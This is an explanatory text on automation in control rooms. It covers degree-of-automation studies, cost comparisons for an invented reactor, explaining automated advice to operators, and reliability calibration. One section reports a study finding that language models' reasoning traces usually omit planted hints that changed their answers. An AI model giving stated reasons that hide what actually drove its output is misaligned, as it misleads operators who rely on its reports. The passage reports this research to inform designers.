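Most of the people in those experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, reports a test of whether the trade-off also appears among professionals, using licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures for the pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and a valve failed to close during the work.

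Crews with more automation did not handle the failure worse, and the expected effect on workload did not appear. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they had already described four studies that disillusioned them, in the context of simulator research going back to 1997.

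Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, and gave five reasons.

- The valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automated aid itself fails or gives wrong advice.
- The awareness measure asked crews which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
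- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a gain in routine work set against a loss in failures.

The objection to the awareness measure is the most damaging, because the claim that automation improved awareness depends on that measure. The study also had only eight crews, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none, though Jamieson and Skraaning could fairly answer that a very large effect should have been visible. They suspect that any effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. The crews' ratings deserve some weight, but not much, given how poorly pilots judged their own knowledge of automation.

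The objection about the valve is correct about the lumberjack model, but it makes the model less useful to a plant. Much of the trouble operators face starts in the equipment while the automation works as designed. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software was responding to a faulty sensor. In the invented control room, the reaction produces a bad batch while the cooling system works correctly. This situation is closer to Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment than to the sudden loss of an aid.

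Their result still does not show that automating the cooling system is harmless. The nuclear crews' aid helped them through a procedure and would not be expected to hide the stuck valve, whereas a controller that keeps correcting the temperature hides the excess heat. A plant could learn more by testing its own crews with a fault that the automation conceals.

Other studies of complex work have not settled the matter. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports that research with expert participants, a complex simulation and three realistic levels of automation confirmed some of the laboratory results, which suggests that laboratory findings apply at least partly to control rooms. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined people using two aids at once in simulated air traffic control. A simple aid that highlighted aircraft could help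 people cope when a more advanced aid failed. But if the highlighting failed as well, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. Automating only the information stage therefore also carries a risk.

### How laboratory tasks differ from control-room work

The laboratory experiments mostly measure the loss of current information. A student who learned the task that morning has no long-held skill to lose, and a trial of a few minutes is too short to show the effect of ten years of watching. A designer therefore can't conclude from the size of the effect in these experiments whether operators' skills will fade.

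Failures are also much more frequent in the laboratory than in a plant. Kaber and Endsley's students lost the automation three times in ten minutes, so they could expect it, while the operators of the invented reactor may go a year between bad batches. Laboratory failures also tend to be random, whereas plant failures usually have causes that an experienced operator can learn to recognise, such as warm cooling water in August. The rarity of real failures probably makes the problem worse than the experiments suggest, and their recognisable causes probably make it milder. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

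Professional crews have procedures, alarms and colleagues to help them, but they may also have more to do. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a driving-simulator study in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers who had also been doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever took longer to regain control and left their lane more often than when they had only watched the road. An experiment that gives people no second task may miss this effect. In a control room, the second task might be a phone call about tomorrow's deliveries.

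Responding to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on how an individual processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The four stages are one such model. A crew member may, for instance, add a little solvent partly to see how the temperature changes, so that gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and acting all happen together. The stages are still useful for listing what a program does, but they describe what the operator does less reliably.

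Office work differs even more from the work in these experiments. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what applies to automated business processes. They note that the field has concentrated on sensory and motor tasks, often in emergencies. Supervising automated invoices is different work and usually allows more time, so the numbers above should not be applied directly to an accounts department.

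### An expected-cost comparison

The experiments suggest that automation can reduce errors in routine work but lead to more bad decisions in rare cases. A designer still has to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and can compare the two kinds of error explicitly by multiplying the number of each by the harm each one causes.

The figures below are invented. Under full automation, the cooling system makes the 1,000 temperature corrections alone, and operators who have not been controlling the cooling decide what to do with the 4 bad batches. Under shared control, operators choose the cooling for each stage of a batch and the system carries it out. The operators make more routine errors than the system would, but they are better prepared for a bad batch. Losses are expressed as multiples of the loss from one routine error.

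| | Full automation | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors in 1,000 cases | 0.5%, or 5 | 2%, or 20 |
| Cost at 1 each | 5 | 20 |
| Bad decisions in 4 ad hoc cases | 40%, or 1.6 | 20%, or 0.8 |
| Cost at 50 each | 80 | 40 |
| Total cost a year | 85 | 60 |

Shared control costs 15 more than full automation in routine work and saves 40 on bad batches. If *c* is the cost of a bad ad hoc decision, the two arrangements cost the same when 5 + 1.6*c* = 20 + 0.8*c*, which gives *c* = 18.75 and a total of 35 for each. Full automation is cheaper when *c* is lower.

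The same sum shows how far each of the other inputs would have to move, on its own, to produce a tie.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the totals tie | Where the plant could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad ad hoc decision | 50 | 18.75 | Accounts for lost batches, guesswork for accidents |
| Bad batches a year | 4 | 1.5 | Plant records |
| Routine errors under shared control | 2% | 4.5% | A year's trial |
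| Bad decisions under full automation | 40% | 27.5% | Many years of cases, or simulator tests |
| Bad decisions under shared control | 20% | 32.5% | Many years of cases, or simulator tests |

The rates of bad decisions are the hardest to measure. The plant would need about 80 bad batches under each arrangement to distinguish a rate of 40 percent from one of 20 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 4 bad batches a year, that would take about 40 years, 20 under each arrangement in turn. A simulator can supply more cases, but operators using it know that something is about to happen.

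The average cost of a bad decision is also hard to estimate, because it can depend heavily on rare accidents. Most bad decisions might waste a batch at a cost of 50, while one in a hundred leads to an accident costing 5,000. The average is then 99.5, about twice the assumed figure, and the saving from shared control grows from 25 to about 65. Accidents account for about half of that average, but a plant that has never had one can't estimate their frequency from its own records.

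These rates also change over time. In the first year of full automation, the veterans still remember how to run the reactor, so they might make bad decisions only 20 percent of the time. The total for full automation would then be 5 + 40 = 45, which is 15 less than for shared control. As veterans forget or leave, the rate might climb to 40 percent and reverse the result. A one-year pilot would therefore make full automation look better, even though it would be worse in the long run.

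The comparison also leaves out wages for the extra work, the price of the equipment, and possible improvements to the arrangements. If a better display cut bad decisions under full automation to 25 percent, the total would fall to 55 and full automation would be cheaper. A designer should therefore compare the arrangements at their best, with the displays and training each would actually have.

### Four arrangements and what favours each

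Full automation with an automatic shutdown suits a process that is cheap to stop and safe once stopped. Nobody then has to make an ad hoc decision in a hurry, so it hardly matters if operators lose the knowledge to make one. The sensors must be good enough to detect trouble without constant false alarms. At the invented reactor, stopping means dumping the batch. Suppose the system dumped all 4 bad batches a year and never a good one. Full automation would then cost less than shared control only if each dumped batch cost less than 13.75. At 30 per batch, the total would be 125, more than either arrangement in the table.

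Where stopping is expensive and the operator has a few minutes to think, it makes more sense to automate the information and leave the choice to the operator. The program could show how far the valve has opened and when the cooling is likely to reach its limit. This stays on the safer side of the boundary proposed in the meta-analysis, though that boundary may not be reliable. The operator still needs regular practice in choosing. Someone who has taken no part in 1,000 routine corrections may not know what to do about a failing batch, even with an excellent chart of it. The air traffic study suggests also letting operators see the raw readings, so that they can notice when the program has highlighted the wrong ones.

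Alternatively, the operator can choose and the machine can check. This works when nobody can specify what a good decision looks like but engineers can specify some of the bad ones. For example, a program can't determine for certain whether a batch is worth saving, but it can easily detect that the operator is about to add reactant while the cooling is at its limit, and ask for confirmation or refuse. Such checks are particularly useful against dropped conditions, because the program still applies exceptions that the operator has not met for five years. The operator also keeps practising. However, operators may take the absence of a warning for approval, when the program has checked only the three or four dangers its designers thought of. The display should therefore list what the program has checked.

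A company can make up for the rarity of ad hoc cases by assigning them to separate specialists. Suppose it runs ten reactors like the invented one, with a total of 40 bad batches a year. Four specialists would handle 10 each, whereas each crew would handle less than one. That is enough for the specialists to gain experience and for the company to learn something about their success rate. This arrangement suits cases that are similar across sites and develop slowly enough for someone to call for help.

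The specialist will know more than the crew about bad batches in general but less about this one. The crew has to notice the problem, call early and describe what has happened, including things that no sensor records. The specialist should look at the readings before hearing the crew's explanation, to avoid adopting a wrong diagnosis, as the supervisors did in the Michigan pipeline rupture. The company must also decide who has the authority to dump a batch before the specialist can get to a computer.

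A combination of these arrangements seems best for the invented reactor. An independent shutdown would stop a runaway reaction, which leaves no time for judgement. For slower problems, the program would show the trend in cooling, the operator would choose the cooling, and the program would check that choice against known dangers. A specialist on call would help with batches that can wait an hour. Operators would also choose the cooling in some ordinary batches, to keep in practice.

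## Explaining the automation's actions when no procedure applies

The operator of the invented reactor decides what to do about a bad batch, but the cooling controller keeps working in the meantime. Suppose the mixture starts to foam in a way the manual does not cover. Before adding solvent, the operator wants to know why the cooling valve has been opening for the past hour and what the controller will do once the solvent goes in. General knowledge of the controller's states helps the operator understand the answers but isn't enough to work them out, because they depend on tonight's batch. The operator needs an *explanation*, meaning information about why an automated function produced a particular output or action.

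### Why operators cannot work out the reasons alone

When a controller holds the temperature steady, a simple heat balance shows where else to look for trouble. Let *C* be the heat needed to warm the batch by one degree, *H* the heat that the reaction gives off each second, and *W* the heat that the cooling water carries away each second. The temperature *T* then follows the equation

*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *H* − *W*

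While the controller holds *T* constant, the left side is zero, so *W* equals *H*. Anyone who wants to know how fast the batch is reacting therefore has to look at the cooling.

Suppose each kilogram of cooling water warms by 10 degrees and so removes about 42 kilojoules. At 2 kilograms a second, the water removes about 84 kilowatts. An hour later the flow has doubled and the water removes about 167 kilowatts, yet the screen has shown 80 degrees the whole time. If the valve can pass at most 5 kilograms a second, the limit is about 209 kilowatts. A batch whose heat output grows by 3 kilowatts a minute will reach that limit in about 14 minutes. These figures are rough, since water usually warms less when it flows faster. An operator with the right readings could do these calculations, but probably not while a batch is foaming.

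The controller at least follows rules that an engineer wrote, but programs trained on past data are often much harder to trace. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) note that many plants could draw on several hundred sensor signals, and that the most accurate models give almost no insight into how they turn such signals into a result. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to provide that insight. They add that operators usually have to respond quickly, while process engineers have more time and more theoretical knowledge.

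Some of the automation's reasons are also assumptions that no screen shows. The 14-minute forecast assumes heat output keeps growing at the same rate, so it is wrong as soon as someone slows the feed.

Trying something and watching the result is often too slow to help. *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a pulp mill where an operator's adjustment typically takes several hours to show its effect, and by then other things have changed as well.

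### What an ad hoc decision needs explained

When no procedure specifies which facts matter, the operator has to work that out. Four questions about the automation come up in almost any such case. The answers below are for the foaming batch in the invented control room.

| Question | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| What is it doing, and what is it aiming at? | Holding the batch at 80 degrees; valve 80% open, up from 40% an hour ago |
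| Which inputs and constraints produced this? | Main thermometer; heat output up from 84 to 167 kilowatts; full flow removes 209 |
| What did it leave out? | Foam, because no sensor measures it; any change in the feed during the next 14 minutes |
| What will it do if I change something? | If you add solvent, the valve will partly close and then open again |

The first answer should include the automation's aim, because it can differ from the operator's. The controller is holding a temperature, and its program includes nothing about whether the batch is worth saving.

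People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, as the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded from a review of social-science research on explanation. An operator might ask why the controller opened the valve instead of cutting the feed. If the operator learns of the constraint that the controller has no control over the feed, they know that cutting it is still an option.

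Information about what the automation left out is the hardest to supply. Designers can list the sensors the program reads and the assumptions they built into it, but they can't list everything they didn't think of. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision aid that explains its reasoning and also notifies people when it lacks the data to recommend anything. Such a notice works for gaps that engineers foresaw. A program can report a missing thermometer reading, but it won't report that foam might block a vent if nobody wrote that possibility into it.

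The fourth question matters because the task is interactive. Suppose the solvent goes in cold and absorbs 50 kilowatts while it warms. To hold 80 degrees, the controller now has to remove only 117 of the 167 kilowatts, so it closes the valve to about 56 percent. An operator who sees the valve closing may conclude that the reaction is slowing, when it is giving off as much heat as before. In a few minutes the solvent will be warm and the valve will open again. A display that plotted the reaction's full heat output, including the heat the solvent absorbs, would prevent this mistake.

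### People solving problems with a machine adviser

Many early expert systems asked the questions, and the person gathered the answers and carried out the advice. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used such a system to diagnose faulty equipment. Technicians who formed their own idea of the fault and steered the system did better than those who only supplied data and followed instructions. An explanation of each step is of limited use to someone who has no view of the whole problem to compare it with.

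In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested what happens when a computer's advice is wrong. They had 30 airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute aircraft around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had both tools and received a proposed route automatically at the start of each case.

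For one flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program proposed a poor route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it accepted the narrow gap between the storms as safe. A route to the west was better.

| | Drew routes themselves | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: flew the computer's route past a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
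| San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| San Antonio: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues argue that *overreliance*, which means accepting an automated output that one should have rejected, is too shallow an explanation of the poor choices to guide a designer. The bottom row of the table supports them. Pilots who received the bad proposal worked out more alternatives than anyone else. Several of them drew the western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining it the same way. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

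The first case suggests what was missing. The computer's route passed close to a storm, and most of the pilots who drew their own routes kept further away. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on the map where the route met the storm, and they then began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots who didn't draw their own routes viewed the finished route on a national map, where it looked fine.

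The pilots who received automatic proposals were also told that the route was chosen because it avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. This reason was true and answered the question about constraints, but it left out the assumption that the forecast was exact. An explanation can therefore be correct and still omit the fact that would have changed the decision.

The San Antonio difference could be due to chance. With ten pilots in each group, a gap as wide as 1 against 4 in that direction would occur about 15 percent of the time even if the designs made no difference. The difference in the first case is much larger and very unlikely to be chance, but every route chosen there was reasonable. Together, the cases are good evidence that automatic proposals change what people look at, but only suggestive evidence that they lead to worse decisions.

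The proposals also had some benefits. In another case, four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one went east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

Drawing the route did not guarantee a good choice either, since one pilot found the poor eastern route without help. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for programs that fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. That person also needs to see the facts on which the program is likely to fail.

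Another way to give advice is through a critiquing system, which takes the problem and the user's own partial or finished solution and responds with criticism. According to a report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, such systems are well suited to open-ended work because they can operate with limited knowledge. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested one with medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood samples. Across four cases, those with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often than those without support (*p* < 0.000005).

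That *p*-value makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. We also can't tell from this comparison whether criticism works better than a recommendation, because the other group received neither. A stronger argument for criticism as a form of explanation is that a comment such as "you have not ruled out a clogged filter" addresses reasoning the operator has just done, so it can be short, and the operator already has the context to judge it.

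In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tried a third approach. They changed the order in which people received information, without explaining the AI adviser. People recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of these also had to answer a question about each. Others saw only the planned trajectory. Everyone gave a judgement before learning the adviser's. In one phase with 90 people, the adviser was always right about the trajectory. In another, also with 90, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants had not been told about.

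People who saw the situation first made better judgments before and after hearing the advice, and were better at working out where the adviser went wrong. This fits what happened to the pilots who had to look at the storm. But the participants were beginners with no time limit, so the study can't show whether an operator with 14 minutes left would also benefit.

### What process operators do with explanations

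Kotriwala and colleagues, most of them at the automation company ABB, describe a mismatch that is close to Bainbridge's irony. Plants run with a high degree of automation while production is stable, and offer operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. They put forward five theses about explanations in such plants:

1. Explanations are critical, because operators are known to switch off advanced controllers they have lost confidence in and will probably do the same with unexplained AI.
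2. Operators mostly need to know why the program produced this particular output, and less about how it works in general.
3. The choice of explanation method is key, and the time people need to understand an explanation counts as well as the time a computer needs to produce it.
4. Explanations should adapt to the situation and the person.
5. The plant's own experts should stay in charge and be able to correct the AI.

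They call these claims theses because the claims still need empirical validation. On the third, they knew of only one publication that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation, even though research in this field is meant to help people under time pressure.

EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners (May 2022 to April 2025), then brought explanations into real control rooms. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with eight operators at a copper plant and six at a pulp mill. A neural network forecast how much copper the plant would recover, or how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) would remain in the pulp. The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and each sensor's *feature importance*, a number for how much its readings had influenced the forecast.

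Most operators did not understand the importance chart at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often thought an important sensor was a cause of the predicted change, so they were puzzled to find past lignin readings among the important inputs to a lignin forecast. Past readings are often good predictors of future ones, but operators cannot change them to affect the outcome. The copper model also used the day of the month, which is not part of how operators think about the process.

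This kind of misreading could do harm. An operator of the invented reactor who sees that the water outlet temperature was the most important input to a forecast might mistake it for a cause and try to change that temperature rather than the reaction heating the water.

Operators also misunderstood the dashboard in other ways. Some read the bands showing past accuracy as limits they should keep the process within. Most thought the model could adjust its own inputs to improve the results, and a few thought it was adjusting the plant. They were used to automatic functions that act, so they assumed that this one did too. An operator who believes that a forecasting program is already correcting the problem may wait for a correction that never comes. A display should therefore make clear whether the program is only predicting or also acting before it gives any reasons.

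The chart still helped operators by guiding them to the sensors worth looking at first. They then compared trends from several sensors, as they normally do when something goes wrong. The dashboard could not show all the sensors at once, so they had to scroll and remember values. Feature importance seems to work better as a guide to the evidence than as the explanation itself.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that trust grows when an explanation features the variables operators consider essential, even if the model does not give them the same weight. Displaying these variables next to a forecast is sensible, because operators can check the forecast against familiar trends. But presenting them as the explanation for the forecast is dangerous, because an explanation built to match what operators expect will look equally convincing when the model has used something irrelevant.

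The guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* recommends evaluating the AI's output and its explanation separately, and notes that operators often do not distinguish the two. A good forecast can come with a misleading explanation. An accurate explanation is especially useful when the forecast is bad, because it shows the operator why to ignore the forecast.

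Hashmati and colleagues interviewed five pulp-mill operators, who wanted brief, direct exchanges with the system, much like talking to a colleague but without the tact. One wanted the system to answer an operator's proposal with a question or suggestion. This is close to a critiquing system, although the operators were describing what they would like and had not tested it.

These studies involved few people, and the published results are mostly what operators told the researchers. The results are convincing evidence of misunderstandings, and if even a handful of experienced operators misread a chart, that is a good reason to change it. But the studies do not show that better explanations lead to better decisions when a batch goes wrong.

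### When explanations make decisions worse

An explanation can make a wrong answer more believable, and it can take time the operator does not have. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which showing people more of how a model worked made them less able to notice and correct a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to process. If that happened in a control room, the operator would be better off with no explanation and a clear view of the sensors.

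A good deal of evidence supports the objection. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) start from the common finding that people accept wrong AI answers about as often with an explanation as without one. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that most explanations do not make checking easier. They varied that effort in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

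A maze suits this argument unusually well, because anyone can verify a marked path by following it. An operator can't test a decision about saving a batch that way, but can check parts of it, and a designer can build the explanation around those parts. For example, if the program says "The cooling will reach its limit in 14 minutes, because it is removing 167 of a possible 209 kilowatts and the figure is rising by 3 a minute", the operator can check the flow meter and redo the division. There is nothing to check in "This batch resembles earlier failures, with a similarity of 0.83". If the program can only produce the second kind of output, it should at least show the earlier batches, so that the operator can see whether they foamed.

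How much the objection about time matters also depends on the case, and a designer can estimate it. If stopping the feed and getting the solvent ready takes 8 of the 14 minutes, the operator has 6 minutes to understand the situation and decide. An explanation that takes 4 minutes to absorb leaves 2 for the decision, so it would have to be very good to be worth reading. One that takes 20 seconds hardly affects the schedule. A 4-minute explanation might be well worth reading in the pulp mill, where adjustments take hours to work.

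### Reasons that language models give

An AI agent built on a language model can answer all four questions in fluent sentences and take follow-up questions, which no earlier display could do. But the model generates its explanation of its reasons in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be plausible, and even correct about the plant, without describing what led to the advice.

Many recent models write out a *reasoning trace*, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) tested whether the trace accurately records how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the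 hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent, so both models usually left out a hint that had evidently changed their answer.

Both models date from early 2025 and were tested on exam questions with planted hints rather than on reactor operation, so the percentages won't carry over to whatever agent a plant buys. The tests still show that a detailed and sensible trace is not enough to establish what produced an answer. Anyone who wants to rely on an agent's traces needs evidence from that agent.

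The reasons can still be useful to an operator. Suppose the agent in the invented plant recommends dumping the batch because the cooling water is unusually warm and the cooling will therefore run out. The operator can check both statements. If they are true, they count in favour of dumping the batch, however the agent reached its recommendation. But the operator can't conclude that the agent would have advised otherwise if the water had been colder, so the stated reason is a poor guide to when the agent's advice will change or fail.

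Engineers can test directly whether the warm water influenced the agent's advice. They copy the case, lower the water temperature in the copy, and run each version 20 times, because the agent may answer differently from one run to the next. If it recommends dumping 18 times in each version, the warm water probably had little effect on the advice. Engineers also need to change related readings, such as the flow, which would be lower if the water were colder. Kotriwala and colleagues warn that changing signals one at a time can create conditions that never occur in a real process, and how a model behaves under those conditions reveals little about how it behaves in the plant. These tests are better done in a quiet week than during a bad batch.

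The software around the agent can supply part of the explanation more reliably than the agent can. An ordinary log can record which sensor readings the agent received, when they were taken, and which commands it sent. If the log shows that the agent never received the flow reading, operators have reason to doubt advice that cites the flow. But the log doesn't show which of the recorded readings influenced the advice.

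### Choosing the content, timing and form

To choose what an explanation includes, a designer can start with the four questions and remove whatever the operator can already see or could not act on. This would usually remove feature importance or reduce it to links to the relevant trends. The assumptions should stay, even though they make the advice look less certain. The pilots' computer would have been more useful if it had added "this route is safe only if both storms stay where the forecast puts them".

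A program that recommends an action can also show the best alternative of a different kind. Layton and colleagues propose showing the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. For the foaming batch, the program might show the best way to save it and the best way to rework it, along with what each depends on. Layton and colleagues caution that people may then consider only the options on the screen. The operator should therefore be able to enter another option and have the program work out its consequences.

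The best time to explain depends on how long the operator has to act. The screen should show the trend in heat output throughout every batch, because an operator who first sees it after the alarm won't know what a normal trend looks like. If the operator has minutes, the automation can wait to give its recommendation until the operator has assessed the situation and formed a view, but if there are only seconds, it should give the recommendation first, with the one fact that would show it to be wrong. Longer explanations should be available on request and again after the batch, when the crew has time to learn from them.

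Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend numbers, icons and pop-up messages for simple and predictable situations, and continuous graphs that are always visible for complex and uncertain ones. They also recommend that displays compare present values with past ones and with what people expected. They based this advice on a review of 120 articles and revised it after designers and human-factors practitioners had tried it out, but it still needs testing on operators' decisions. A bad batch is complex and uncertain, so the display in the invented control room would plot the heat output against that of a normal batch, with a line at the cooling limit. Assumptions and omissions are hard to draw, so they are better written as short sentences beside the graph.

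Whatever the designer chooses, some explanations will fail with real operators. The following signs are worth looking for in trials and in the plant's records:

- *Operators can repeat the explanation but can't predict what the automation will do next.* A trial can stop partway through and ask them.
- *They accept wrong advice as often as they did without the explanation.* A simulator session with some deliberately wrong advice will show this, whereas asking operators whether they find the explanation helpful will not.
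- *They reject good advice more often than before.* The explanation may be drawing attention to details that look odd but don't matter, such as the day of the month.
- *They take a weight for a cause, or a range of past errors for a target.* Listening to two operators discuss the display is often enough to find this out.
- *They decide later and no better.* The explanation is costing more time than it is worth.
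- *They rebuild the same trends by hand in every case.* Some checking is healthy, but if they always need the same three sensors, those belong in the explanation.
- *The explanation stays the same when the facts behind it change.* It may be a stock phrase, or an account that has little to do with how the program reached its output.
- *They stop opening it, or switch the function off.* Before ordering more training, managers should find out whether the operators are right.

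## Showing how reliable the automation is in the case at hand

An operator who knows why a program recommends dumping a batch still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. To decide, the operator needs a *reliability cue*, which is information about how likely an automated function is to be right in the present case. Such cues are meant to support *calibrated reliance*, which is relying on automation when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

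### Averages, classes of cases and single outputs

Suppose the invented plant has a program that recommends an action whenever a batch drifts from its planned temperature. In one year, its recommendation is right in 995 of the 1,000 routine cases and in 2 of the 4 bad batches.

| Kind of reliability | Question it answers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability | How often is the program right overall? | 997 of 1,004, or 99.3% |
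| Reliability for a class of cases | How often is it right about bad batches? | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Confidence in one output | How likely is it to be right about tonight's batch? | Depends on tonight's readings |

The average is accurate but almost useless to someone with a bad batch. It would have been 99.1 percent if the program had been wrong about all 4 and 99.5 percent if it had been right about all 4.

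The class figure is more relevant to tonight's case, but it rests on very little data. With 2 successes in 4 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 93 percent. A narrower class, such as batches that foam, would resemble tonight's case more closely but might contain one case or none.

### Calibration

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outputs are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a model should be correct 80 percent of the time when it assigns a probability of 80 percent. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, since any single output is either right or wrong.

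Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 60 with a confidence of 90 percent and 40 with a confidence of 60 percent. It is calibrated if 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right. If only 42 of the first group are right, the program is overconfident in that group by 20 percentage points. Researchers often average these gaps, weighting each by its number of outputs, and call the result the *expected calibration error*. In this example, it is (60 × 20 + 40 × 0) / 100, or 12 percentage points.

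To be useful, a program's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The invented plant's program could attach 99.3 percent confidence to every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated over the year, even though it is right about only half of the bad batches. Buyers of such a program should therefore ask separately for its calibration on difficult cases.

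### Why operators cannot learn this from experience

If an automated function fails in a fraction *f* of cases, its chance of handling *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, an operator needs to see enough successes in a row that a function with a 1 percent failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing them. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 299 cases without a failure.

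Routine corrections provide 299 cases in under four months. Bad batches occur 4 times a year, so the plant would need 75 years to collect that many, and a single crew, which sees 0.8 a year, would need about 370. One failure raises the requirement to 473 cases. Even showing that the failure rate is below 10 percent, a much looser standard, takes 29 cases without a failure, or about seven years for the plant, and any update to the program may restart the count.

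Operators also often don't find out whether an output they accepted was right, as with the batches they dump. If the crews always follow the program, they learn about its failed rescues but not about the batches it mistakenly told them to dump, so they may come to think that its advice to dump is always right. The plant could recover some of this information by keeping a small sample of each dumped batch and trying the rescue on it in the laboratory, though a flask loses heat much faster than a reactor.

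### How trust responds to experience

*Trust in automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is the most influential account of why people rely on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, and trust is only one of the things that affect it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may rely on a controller they distrust because they have even less confidence in themselves.

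Lee and See also use the word calibration for trust, to mean how well the level of trust matches what the automation can do. They add two other qualities, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely an operator's trust varies between good and poor automation. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to a particular function or mode, and to present conditions rather than the long-term average. If an operator trusts the invented program equally in routine drifts and in bad batches, that trust has low specificity, even if its level matches the 99.3 percent average.

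Three kinds of information can support trust:

- *Performance* is what the automation has done so far, including its success rate.
- *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation.
- *Purpose* is what its designers meant it for.

The automation has hardly any performance record on bad batches, so operators need more information about its process and purpose there than in routine work, where a success rate may be enough.

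Lee and See describe trust and reliance as affecting each other. People seldom use automation they distrust, so they see little of what it can do, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover after the automation improves. One line of research they cite used an equation in which trust responds gradually to events. The equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in overall patterns of reliance.

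A gradual response would cause trouble in the invented plant. Suppose an operator's trust moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. After 20 successful corrections, about a week's work, only 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of the drop from a failed rescue remains. By the next bad batch, the failure has almost no effect on trust. Real operators probably remember a lost batch for longer. Some studies also found that people who lost trust in a faulty controller kept trusting similar, independent ones. But the plant's routine and difficult recommendations come from the same program and appear on the same screen, so operators have less reason to separate them.

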